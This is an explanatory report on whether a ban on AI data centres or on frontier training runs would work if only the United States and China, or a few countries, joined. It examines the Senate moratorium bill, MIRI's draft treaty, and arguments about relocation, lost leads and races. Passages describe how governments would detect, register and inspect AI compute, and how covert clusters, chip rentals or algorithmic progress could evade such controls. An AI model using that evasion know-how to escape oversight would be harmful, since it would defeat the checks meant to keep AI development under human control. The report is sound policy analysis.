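# Would a ban on AI data centres or frontier training work if only a few countries, such as the United States and China, joined?

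## What would be banned, and how to measure whether a ban works

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) by law tend to target computing power, or compute. Some would ban the construction of AI data centres, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies develop and run AI models. Two members of the US Congress introduced such a ban in 2026. Other proposals would limit the amount of computation used to train a single model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has drafted an international agreement based on such a limit.

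A ban would bind only the countries that adopt it. The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, but other countries also have chips, engineers and electricity, and companies can move computers to those countries or rent them there. People therefore disagree about how much a ban would achieve if it covered only the United States and China, only one of them, or both along with a few countries that make chips. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they have different bans in mind and different ideas of what it would mean for a ban to work.

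### Chips, data centres and training runs

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025) defines a data centre, in its simplest form, as "a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems". American data centres of all kinds, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV.

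AI data centres contain AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The common unit for measuring their computing power is the H100-equivalent, which is any quantity of chips with as much computing power as one H100. The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Chips process a batch of text or other data, compute how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by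 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. After the long first run, developers do smaller ones, called post-training, to make the model useful for particular work. Using a finished model to answer users is called inference, and it can run on the same chips as training.

Compute appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects, while algorithms and data are easy to copy. Chips are also expensive, very few companies can make them, and a frontier project needs thousands. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how well governments could find sites of different sizes. A site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because its buildings and power draw reveal it. Intelligence services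 could probably locate a site with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Another advantage of a FLOP count is that a developer can calculate it before the run begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### What each kind of ban leaves alone

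A data-centre moratorium stops the building and upgrading of AI data centres. Existing ones keep running, and their owners may train any model in them, which is a large exemption. If each chip achieves half its peak speed using 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days, and then do so again. The moratorium prevents growth by blocking new sites, such as one that would have opened next year with several times as many chips.

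A training cap forbids training runs above a set size but not construction, so companies could keep building data centres and use them for inference. That capacity would then be available for larger training runs if a government dropped or broke the cap. A cap also doesn't prevent algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the capability that required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier.

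Limits on research are meant to close that gap, but they extend a ban well beyond hardware. A comprehensive ban would restrict data centres, training and research together. The MIRI draft comes closest, though it would control data centres through registration, inspection and possible limits on chip production rather than ban their construction outright. It would still allow the use of existing models, small training runs, and research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity here.

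### The Senate bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. Section 3 defines an AI data centre as a set of buildings and equipment on one site or connected sites, under common ownership or operation, that meets either of two tests. The first is that the facility is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The second is that it has a maximum power above 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

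An inspector could apply the physical test using a wiring plan, though the test would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that has nothing to do with AI. The test of use covers smaller sites too, so a developer could not avoid the ban simply by building 19-megawatt halls. But the bill does not define "at scale", so a regulator or a court would have to.

Construction and upgrading may not "commence or proceed", so work on half-finished sites would stop too. The bill doesn't define upgrading either, which matters because AI chips typically last only a few years. If replacing old racks with newer ones counts as upgrading, American capacity would freeze and then shrink. If it doesn't, each existing data centre would gain compute with every new generation of chips, up to the limit of its power supply.

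The moratorium has no end date. It would lift only when Congress had passed one or more laws that meet a long list of conditions and that expressly terminate it:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release.
- Workers must share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job displacement.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, must receive no subsidies, must create union jobs, and must have the approval of the communities they affect.

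None of these conditions concerns what other countries do. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy, water, noise, wages and finances, but the reports would not have to list the number of chips or the training runs on them.

Section 4 of the bill deals with other countries through an export control, a law that forbids sales to certain countries, users or uses, or requires a licence for them. It would bar the export of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres or in large-scale training or deployment, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. Oddly, a foreign government would need rules on product review, workers and the environment of a kind that the United States has yet to pass, but it would not have to stop construction. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie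 Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the export ban is how the bill would "stop a global race".

Section 4 covers the movement of hardware but does not mention remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company. A firm in a country without comparable laws therefore could not import American chips for its own data centre, but the bill would not stop it from renting chips already running in the United States. An American developer could likewise rent capacity in a new data centre abroad. The section also seems not to cover machines for making chips, since they are used in factories.

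The bill was still in committee in both chambers at the end of August 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and *US HB9442* (2026) pages. On 31 August the Senate version was before the Commerce Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The Associated Press story on WSOC-TV said in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described it in June as unlikely to pass.

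Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to act on several measures, including a data-centre moratorium, before it loses its Senate majority. Leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium in November, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Any bill still pending lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. According to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, the Senate passed a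 milder measure by 62 votes to 33, which would make data centres above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of the electricity grid and now awaits action in the House.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's researchers believe that building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their November 2025 draft is therefore much stricter about training than the Senate bill. It would start with the United States and China, which would both have to consent to every major decision, and other countries would join later.

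The thresholds are easier to grasp as the time chips would take to reach them. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would need to perform 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other times in the table are scaled proportionally from those.

| Size of run | Rule above that size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
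| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 28 hours |

Some existing models already exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a run of any given size more capable. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would hand over the code and grant access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve in writing. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

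The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of the models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Many of these are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters for anyone to run or modify. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10²³ FLOP.

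To make these limits enforceable, each country would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days and record the location, type and number of its chips in a register. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server from Nvidia, would exceed the threshold. A site at the Senate bill's 20-megawatt threshold could power a thousand racks at 20 kilowatts each.

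The limit was set at 16 chips because an unregistered cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run from scratch impractical. The limit gives weaker protection against illegal post-training, since the same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues allow that the limit might have to be lowered to 8 chips, but reaching 10²³ FLOP would still take under five months.

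Registered chips could go on running existing models, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. One possible method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would hamper training but still let existing models run. The research limits would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many unmonitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips from members, although they could still rent monitored ones. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

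### Coverage, depth and leakage

Neither text includes a measure of how well it would work with few members. If we call countries bound by the ban covered countries and all others outside countries, we can build a simple measure from three quantities.

- Coverage, *s*, is the share of the world's relevant activity that takes place under the ban.
- Depth, *d*, is the fraction of that covered activity which the ban removes, compared with what would have happened without it.
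- Leakage, *L*, is the activity that the ban adds in outside countries, as a share of the activity it removes in covered ones.

Set the world's activity without the ban at 1. The ban removes *s* × *d* in the covered countries, and *L* × *s* × *d* reappears elsewhere, so the net cut is

**s × d × (1 − L)**

A ban that covers 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, removes all of it, and loses a fifth of the effect to leakage would cut the world total by about two-thirds (0.82 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.66). Activity in the countries outside the ban would nearly double, from 18 to 34 per cent of the old world total.

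Depth, *d*, depends on what is counted. A moratorium removes nothing on its first day. If compute in the covered countries would otherwise have doubled every year, but the moratorium holds it level, *d* is one half after a year and three quarters after two. With the coverage and leakage of the example, the net cut after one year is then 0.33 rather than 0.66. A training cap with perfect compliance has a depth of 1 if the relevant activity is training above the cap, but close to 0 if it is the total stock of chips, because the chips are used for other work.

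Leakage (*L*) can be above 1 or below 0. If outside governments respond to a ban by racing to take the lead, they may add more AI activity than the covered countries gave up, leaving the world with more than before and *L* above 1. If covered countries stop selling chips, outside countries may have less compute than they would have had without the ban, making *L* negative. Section 4 of the Senate bill is meant to make leakage negative in this way.

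### Three yardsticks

World compute, the quantity in the formula, is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the total amount of AI in use, such as the strain on power supplies. But many advocates of a ban worry instead about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive, or about one very capable system, and world compute can be a misleading measure of those risks.

A second measure is how long a ban delays the date when someone, anywhere, reaches a given capability. Compute has been growing so fast that even a large cut can cause only a short delay. Suppose the leading project's compute falls by two-thirds, as in the example, and then resumes growing fourfold a year, close to the recent trend for frontier training runs. It would regain its old level in about nine months. The delay would be longer if the ban also slowed that growth, but algorithmic progress would shorten it. Scher and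 colleagues use this measure when they guess that, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might take six months to catch up.

The third measure is the most capable project outside the ban. If a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, the largest effort still free to build one matters most, and a percentage of the world total is a poor guide to its size. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk from chips that escape inspection comes from their "absolute number", not just their share of the world's stock.

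The measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and a ban shuts down 99 per cent of them without leakage. The formula gives a nearly perfect score, but 100,000 chips remain. If one government has them all in one place, it can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling, in twelve days at the speed assumed earlier. If the chips are instead divided among fifty countries that do not cooperate, each has 2,000 and needs about nineteen months for the same run.

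A project's capability also depends on more than its chips. An outside developer can start from open-weight models and published methods, so it may be further ahead than you would expect from its hardware. The same measure should also count secret projects inside covered countries, since they escape the ban too.

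## The case that the United States and China are enough

The most detailed argument for a ban led by two countries comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement and has since published posts answering objections to it. The team argues that the United States and China have enough influence over other countries to make their own ban hold almost everywhere. It does not expect a ban to last if only those two countries obey it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two stopped and did nothing about everyone else, the next closest developer would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". That is longer than the six months they give a halt by the United States alone, but far short of the decades they think may be necessary.

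### From chips to a worldwide ban

American and Chinese companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. If both governments halted this work, the projects closest to superintelligence would stop, and only those some way behind would continue.

The remaining projects would need chips, and few firms can make them. In a November 2025 post on countries that do not sign, MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and three Korean and American firms dominate the memory. China is trying to reproduce every step itself, though progress has been slow. If it joined the agreement, outside countries would lose the most likely alternative supplier.

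MIRI argues that without new chips, an outside country could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive cost. The chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. A chip shortage is a serious obstacle to a frontier project, but a minor one to a country that only wants to exceed the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach that ceiling in about twelve days but would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

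The last step in the argument is that the United States and China can influence other countries. According to MIRI, most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both powers, which could therefore offer them a great deal for joining and harm their economies if they refused. Scher and colleagues conclude that a coalition led by the two could either bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. Their condition is that the coalition be "very ASI-concerned", meaning that its governments take the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) very seriously. Less worried governments might sign the same text but never enforce it, because doing so would strain their relations with other countries.

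Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* also argues that governments could monitor and enforce an international ban because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process.

### Who has to be inside

Even in MIRI's account, a coalition led by the United States and China would also need several supplier countries and perhaps a few others with big data centres. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants because of their place in the supply chain. It says outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. MIRI also says it is vital for any country with a very large stock of advanced chips to join.

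Taiwan poses a difficulty because China claims it as its own territory and would be reluctant to treat it as a fellow signatory. Scher and colleagues propose copying how Taiwan takes part in nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could open Taiwan's chip factories to inspection without settling its political status.

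The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body and fund the budget, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other governments could suggest amendments but could not vote on them. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might later admit states with special influence over AI development. Initially, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have no vote, even though the chip embargo would fail without them.

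This was a deliberate change from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier version proposed a fifteen-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have held five seats, and countries elected by region would have held the other ten. Most decisions would have needed only a majority, including whether to order a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

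Scher and colleagues moved to two members because they wanted a body that could change the rules quickly and that reflected who holds power in AI. The drawback is that a challenge inspection now requires consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on each power's intelligence services to make up for this.

The two-member phase might be brief. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged plan in which the United States and China begin by issuing joint declarations and exchanging information. Other countries start to disclose their data centres and large models while those exchanges are still voluntary, and some make their own commitments before the full ban takes effect.

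### Provisions aimed at outside countries

The embargo on AI chips would also cover the equipment for making them. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell other advanced chips to non-member countries. Advanced chips are those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes smartphone processors. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

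Members could trade AI chips fairly freely, but selling chip-making equipment would need the consent of both Council members. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for equipment because a factory can produce chips for many years, whereas the chips last only a few. If equipment were traded as freely as chips, a country could join, build a chip industry and leave. For the same reason, a departing member would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its larger clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them permanently.

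A hardware embargo would achieve much less if outsiders could rent the same chips over a network, which the Senate bill would allow. The MIRI draft also permits rental, but outsiders' training runs in registered facilities would face the same checks as those of members' own companies. Scher and colleagues say that if these checks proved too weak, members could stop renting chips to outsiders or cut off their access to AI models.

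Engineers can also move. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work, so a few departures could help an outside project considerably. The draft therefore forbids members to assist prohibited research, including through funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part on its territory.

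MIRI writes in its post that these duties should apply to people and firms wherever they go, and that researchers should risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. The draft, however, places the duties on governments. To arrest a citizen working abroad, a member would need a national law that applies beyond its borders, and would have to wait until that person came within reach of its own police or another member's. MIRI also proposes discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, and paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive to recruit. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

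Trade measures are meant to weaken the commercial case for staying out. A company in a non-member country would avoid monitoring costs and could undercut competitors in member countries, and those competitors would then lobby their governments against the agreement. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, so that such a company would lose its largest markets. Members could own and use AI chips under supervision, and could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work. Poorer members would also get technical help and have some of their costs paid. A government that mainly wants to run today's models in its hospitals or factories could do so more easily as a member.

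Finally, the draft allows "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, who tries to build superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, a government would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use these actions to annex territory or change a regime.

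The threshold for such action is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because under the draft's definitions members would assume that any unauthorised training above its limits was aimed at superintelligence, even a run no larger than those behind some existing models. Any member could act on its own evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, it apparently could not find against the United States or China without that country's agreement. No member would have to attack outsiders or even spy on them. According to MIRI's summary, members need only assist "reasonable measures" against outsiders, or at least not get in the way.

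### What MIRI concedes

MIRI accepts much of the case against partial bans. It says that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the second-place country would catch up and keep going, and that no pause can fully eliminate the risk unless it covers the whole world, since a single reckless project anywhere could cancel out everyone else's caution. If partial adoption means that careful developers slow down while careless ones race ahead, the risk of a catastrophe or a war may rise for a time, and the coalition may need more intrusive measures to keep control.

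Some of these difficulties would be greatest at the start, when members would have to watch many outside countries and few governments would share the cost. That might discourage small countries from joining. A member could also secretly move its research to an outside country. If one government seemed close to superintelligence and others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

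Algorithmic progress threatens the argument more directly, because it reduces the number of chips an outsider needs. MIRI answers that a state short of compute would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. But at the threefold yearly improvement cited by Scher and colleagues, a country with a hundredth of the coalition's compute would make up the difference in a little over four years. In December 2025, a month after the post, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall as much as sixtyfold a year, which would close the same gap in under fourteen months. Either rate might not continue after a halt, since outsiders would have no new American or Chinese models and methods to learn from, but the whole argument depends on the assumption that catching up would take many years.

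MIRI nevertheless holds that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". The coalition would aim to keep outside projects slow and easy to detect while it persuaded more countries to join. Scher and colleagues, however, say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. They also think the task becomes harder with every year of delay, as chips spread and algorithms improve.

### Objections to the logic

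In *The Coalition*, another post from November 2025, MIRI responds to the many readers who doubt that two rivals would give up such a valuable technology together. It argues that enemies have often cooperated against a greater danger. Its examples include the alliance of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union, and the Second United Front of Chinese Communists and Nationalists against Japan. On this view, the American and Chinese governments would cooperate once they believed that superintelligence threatened them both.

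The comparison explains how an agreement could begin better than it explains how one could last. The wartime allies fought an enemy outside the alliance, while the United States and China would have to restrain their own most advanced companies. MIRI itself calls the Second United Front brief and uneasy, and notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them. A halt might have to last for decades while nothing visibly went wrong, and some politicians would take that as proof that the danger had been exaggerated.

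A comment published with the post suggests that the two powers would have another motive to keep the technology from everyone else, even if they didn't fear losing control of it, because an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would still be frightening in an opponent's hands. Keeping it from others would probably be easier to negotiate than a mutual halt, but it is a different policy. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes nuclear non-proliferation similarly, as an arrangement that lets the nuclear states keep their weapons and tries to stop other countries from getting them.

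MIRI does not think this would work for AI, because dangerous systems are hard to contain while the leaders keep advancing. If the leaders stopped too, an outside country would have to do both the earlier research and the final training run in secret, which would give the coalition more chances to discover the work.

Critics also object that members of an agreement have no right to regulate countries that never signed it. Most of the provisions avoid this problem, because governments may generally choose what to export and which services to import. Article I, however, would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Outside countries have no duty to obey that rule, so the coalition could enforce it only through pressure or force. Scher and colleagues justify the use of force as self-defence under the UN Charter, and argue that open rules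 for using it would deter outsiders and limit abuse.

Some critics prefer slow AI development under international supervision to a long halt, partly because they expect a halt to collapse. One reports that similar arrangements often broke down in war games but doesn't say how. The draft's main protection against this is its withdrawal rule, which requires a country that leaves to give up its AI infrastructure and keeps it subject to protective actions. But the rule needs the departing country's cooperation. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the NPT and pursued nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

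The problem would be far worse if the United States or China left, because these two members supply most of the coalition's power to coerce others, and only one of them would remain to confront the other. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them.

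*Local detours on a narrow path* also raises doubts about the Chinese side. It examines a similar treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI and argues that any global regime depends on a deal with China. It finds that the plan would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party system works. The MIRI draft is at least as vulnerable to misjudging Chinese politics, because it would give Beijing a veto over every major decision.

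## The case that a partial ban fails or backfires

Many opponents of a ban expect it to hurt the country that adopts it while the rest of the world carries on. They make three arguments that are easy to confuse. The relocation argument is that money, chips and staff would go wherever building is legal, so AI progress worldwide would barely slow. The lost-lead argument is that a country that stopped alone would fall behind a rival that kept going. The adverse-selection argument is that only careful developers would obey, leaving the most advanced work to careless ones.

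Opponents of a ban often argue both that American companies would move abroad and that the United States would lose its lead over China, although each argument weakens the other. If American companies could build the same data centres in Norway, they would keep their lead over Chinese companies, though the United States would lose jobs, tax revenue and some control. Chinese companies would narrow the gap only to the extent that American companies could not move.

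### Building where it is legal

Michael Bellaman argues in the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* that a halt to construction "would not slow global AI development" but would send investment and talent elsewhere. He has a stake in the matter because he heads Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association in which about one contractor in seven has data-centre work. Austin Gae, an analyst at the Advancing American Freedom Foundation, argues in The Washington Times (2026) that the Senate bill would push American companies to invest abroad. He names India and the Nordic countries, which have cool weather, cheap electricity and plenty of land.

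Depp (2026) argues in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that when a government forbids a data centre, "the facility simply goes elsewhere", because people still want cloud computing, medical research and AI. Most of his examples are American states, such as New York, which has paused permits for the largest sites for a year. Moving from New York to another state is easier than leaving the United States, because the developer can use the same chips and stay under the same federal law.

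Staff might not have to leave a country that bans data centres. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that people developing advanced AI applications might need to move to regions with enough data centres, but the Senate bill restricts buildings, so an engineer in California could keep working over a network connection to a data centre in Finland. A ban on training or research would give that engineer a much stronger reason to emigrate.

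If all the banned activity moved abroad, leakage would be close to 1. That would require spare capacity abroad, a way to get chips there and a government willing to host them.

The spare capacity that another country needs depends on the type of ban. A moratorium pushes construction abroad, so the other country needs land, power and builders, and the project loses time. A commentary on Freedom Bunker (2026), which strongly opposes the Senate bill, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 24 months to complete in the United States and 42 months in Germany. At those speeds, a project that moved to Germany before breaking ground would open a year and a half late. Under a training cap, a training run can move as soon as an existing data centre abroad has room for it. Relocation is therefore a more serious problem for a cap than for a moratorium, unless the law also covers what companies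 do abroad or controls the renting of chips.

The argument that the Senate bill would drive data centres abroad is weakest on chips. The bill would bar exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, a provision that Gae does not mention. The Freedom Bunker commentary does mention it, and predicts that Beijing would be "delighted to fill both gaps" if America refused both to build at home and to sell abroad. But the commentary also describes access to advanced chips as China's main constraint. If China is short of chips for its own data centres, it would struggle to equip other countries' as well, at least until its chip factories improved.

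Developers also can't count on finding a willing host. According to the same commentary, public opposition has delayed or cancelled about $42 billion of data-centre investment in Europe. The developer's home government may object too. In an August post included in RedState's *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* (2026), President Donald Trump told Americans who opposed data centres that there were "plenty of other places that want them". By 20 November he was threatening "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

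He may not be able to carry out the threat. He had not discussed it with his staff, and only Congress can impose taxes, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes. But a Congress willing to ban construction at home could presumably also restrict American companies' construction abroad. The relocation argument depends on Congress banning construction at home while still allowing those companies to build abroad.

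### A rival that keeps going

Elected officials of both parties tend to argue that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead in AI to China. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that under a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Trump's version of the argument is quoted in the title of a Business Times article, *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

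The Freedom Bunker commentary makes the fullest case. It accepts that the United States is far ahead, with 72 per cent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 against about 10 per cent for China, but argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. The United States leads by that measure too, with 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, but a moratorium would stop those additions. China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly, so the commentary argues that it needs only time to solve its chip problem, and that a moratorium would provide that time.

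How long a lead would last is partly a question of how the follower makes progress. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research at speed *a* and also learns from the leader, closing a fraction *δ* of the gap between them each month. If the leader halts, learning from it yields less and less as the gap narrows, and eventually only the follower's own research matters. A follower that starts a distance *G* behind, and whose own research runs at a constant speed, catches up after

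**T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months**

The ratio *δG/a* is the progress the follower gains from the leader divided by the progress it makes alone. If the follower had been keeping pace from six months behind, with four-fifths of its progress coming from the leader, it would need about twelve months to catch up once the leader stopped.

That is twice as long as MIRI's guess for a halt by the United States alone, but it is not an independent estimate. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much the follower would have to learn from the leader to fit those figures. The model gives a reason to expect that closing a lead takes longer than the lead itself, but only if the follower is weak. A follower with as much compute as the leader, making all its progress through its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months.

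Those times apply to a complete halt, whereas the Senate bill would let American companies keep training in their existing data centres. In Gan's example, the follower's own research starts at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability, and growth in the follower's compute doubles that speed each year. If the leader's compute stopped growing but stayed in full use, the follower's research would take about three years to become as fast, and the follower could not overtake before then. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the three years are not a forecast. They do suggest that a one-year moratorium and an indefinite halt should be judged separately, although critics warn of surrender in both cases.

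Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI and that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). If the United States is that far ahead, it could pause with less risk than in a close race.

### The careful stop and the careless continue

A ban could also make AI more dangerous without delaying it much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to describe how this might happen. Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, precautions slow a country down, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one of the four situations the paper identifies, called "Subversion", the leading country fears disaster and pauses, while the weaker one sees a chance to overtake and races.

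Companies face a similar choice. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, told executives worried about their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anyone who followed that advice would let less worried competitors get ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes a race among developers who want to slow down, or say they want to, but cannot because others would overtake them.

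A law solves part of this problem because it binds a country's careless companies as well as its careful ones. Selection still occurs between countries, and between companies that stay and those that leave to escape the rules.

Gan's model illustrates how badly restraint by one country could backfire. It covers the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human experts in every field. He assumes that the leader, racing at full speed, has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. If a follower also races, the combined risk is 80 per cent. A safety rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling reduces the leader's own risk to 65 per cent but raises the combined risk to 97 per cent. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most powerful, which gives a less careful follower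 time to reach the same dangerous level.

Other kinds of restraint do much better in the same model. If the leader pauses alone for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, the combined risk falls from 80 to 29 per cent. Stopping alone can therefore reduce risk, even against a rival that keeps racing. This result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either one reaches the final level, perhaps because the winner can defend against the other's AI. If the follower instead keeps creating risk until it finishes too, most of the benefit can disappear. For a 24-month pause by both countries, this change raises the risk from 7 to 79 per cent.

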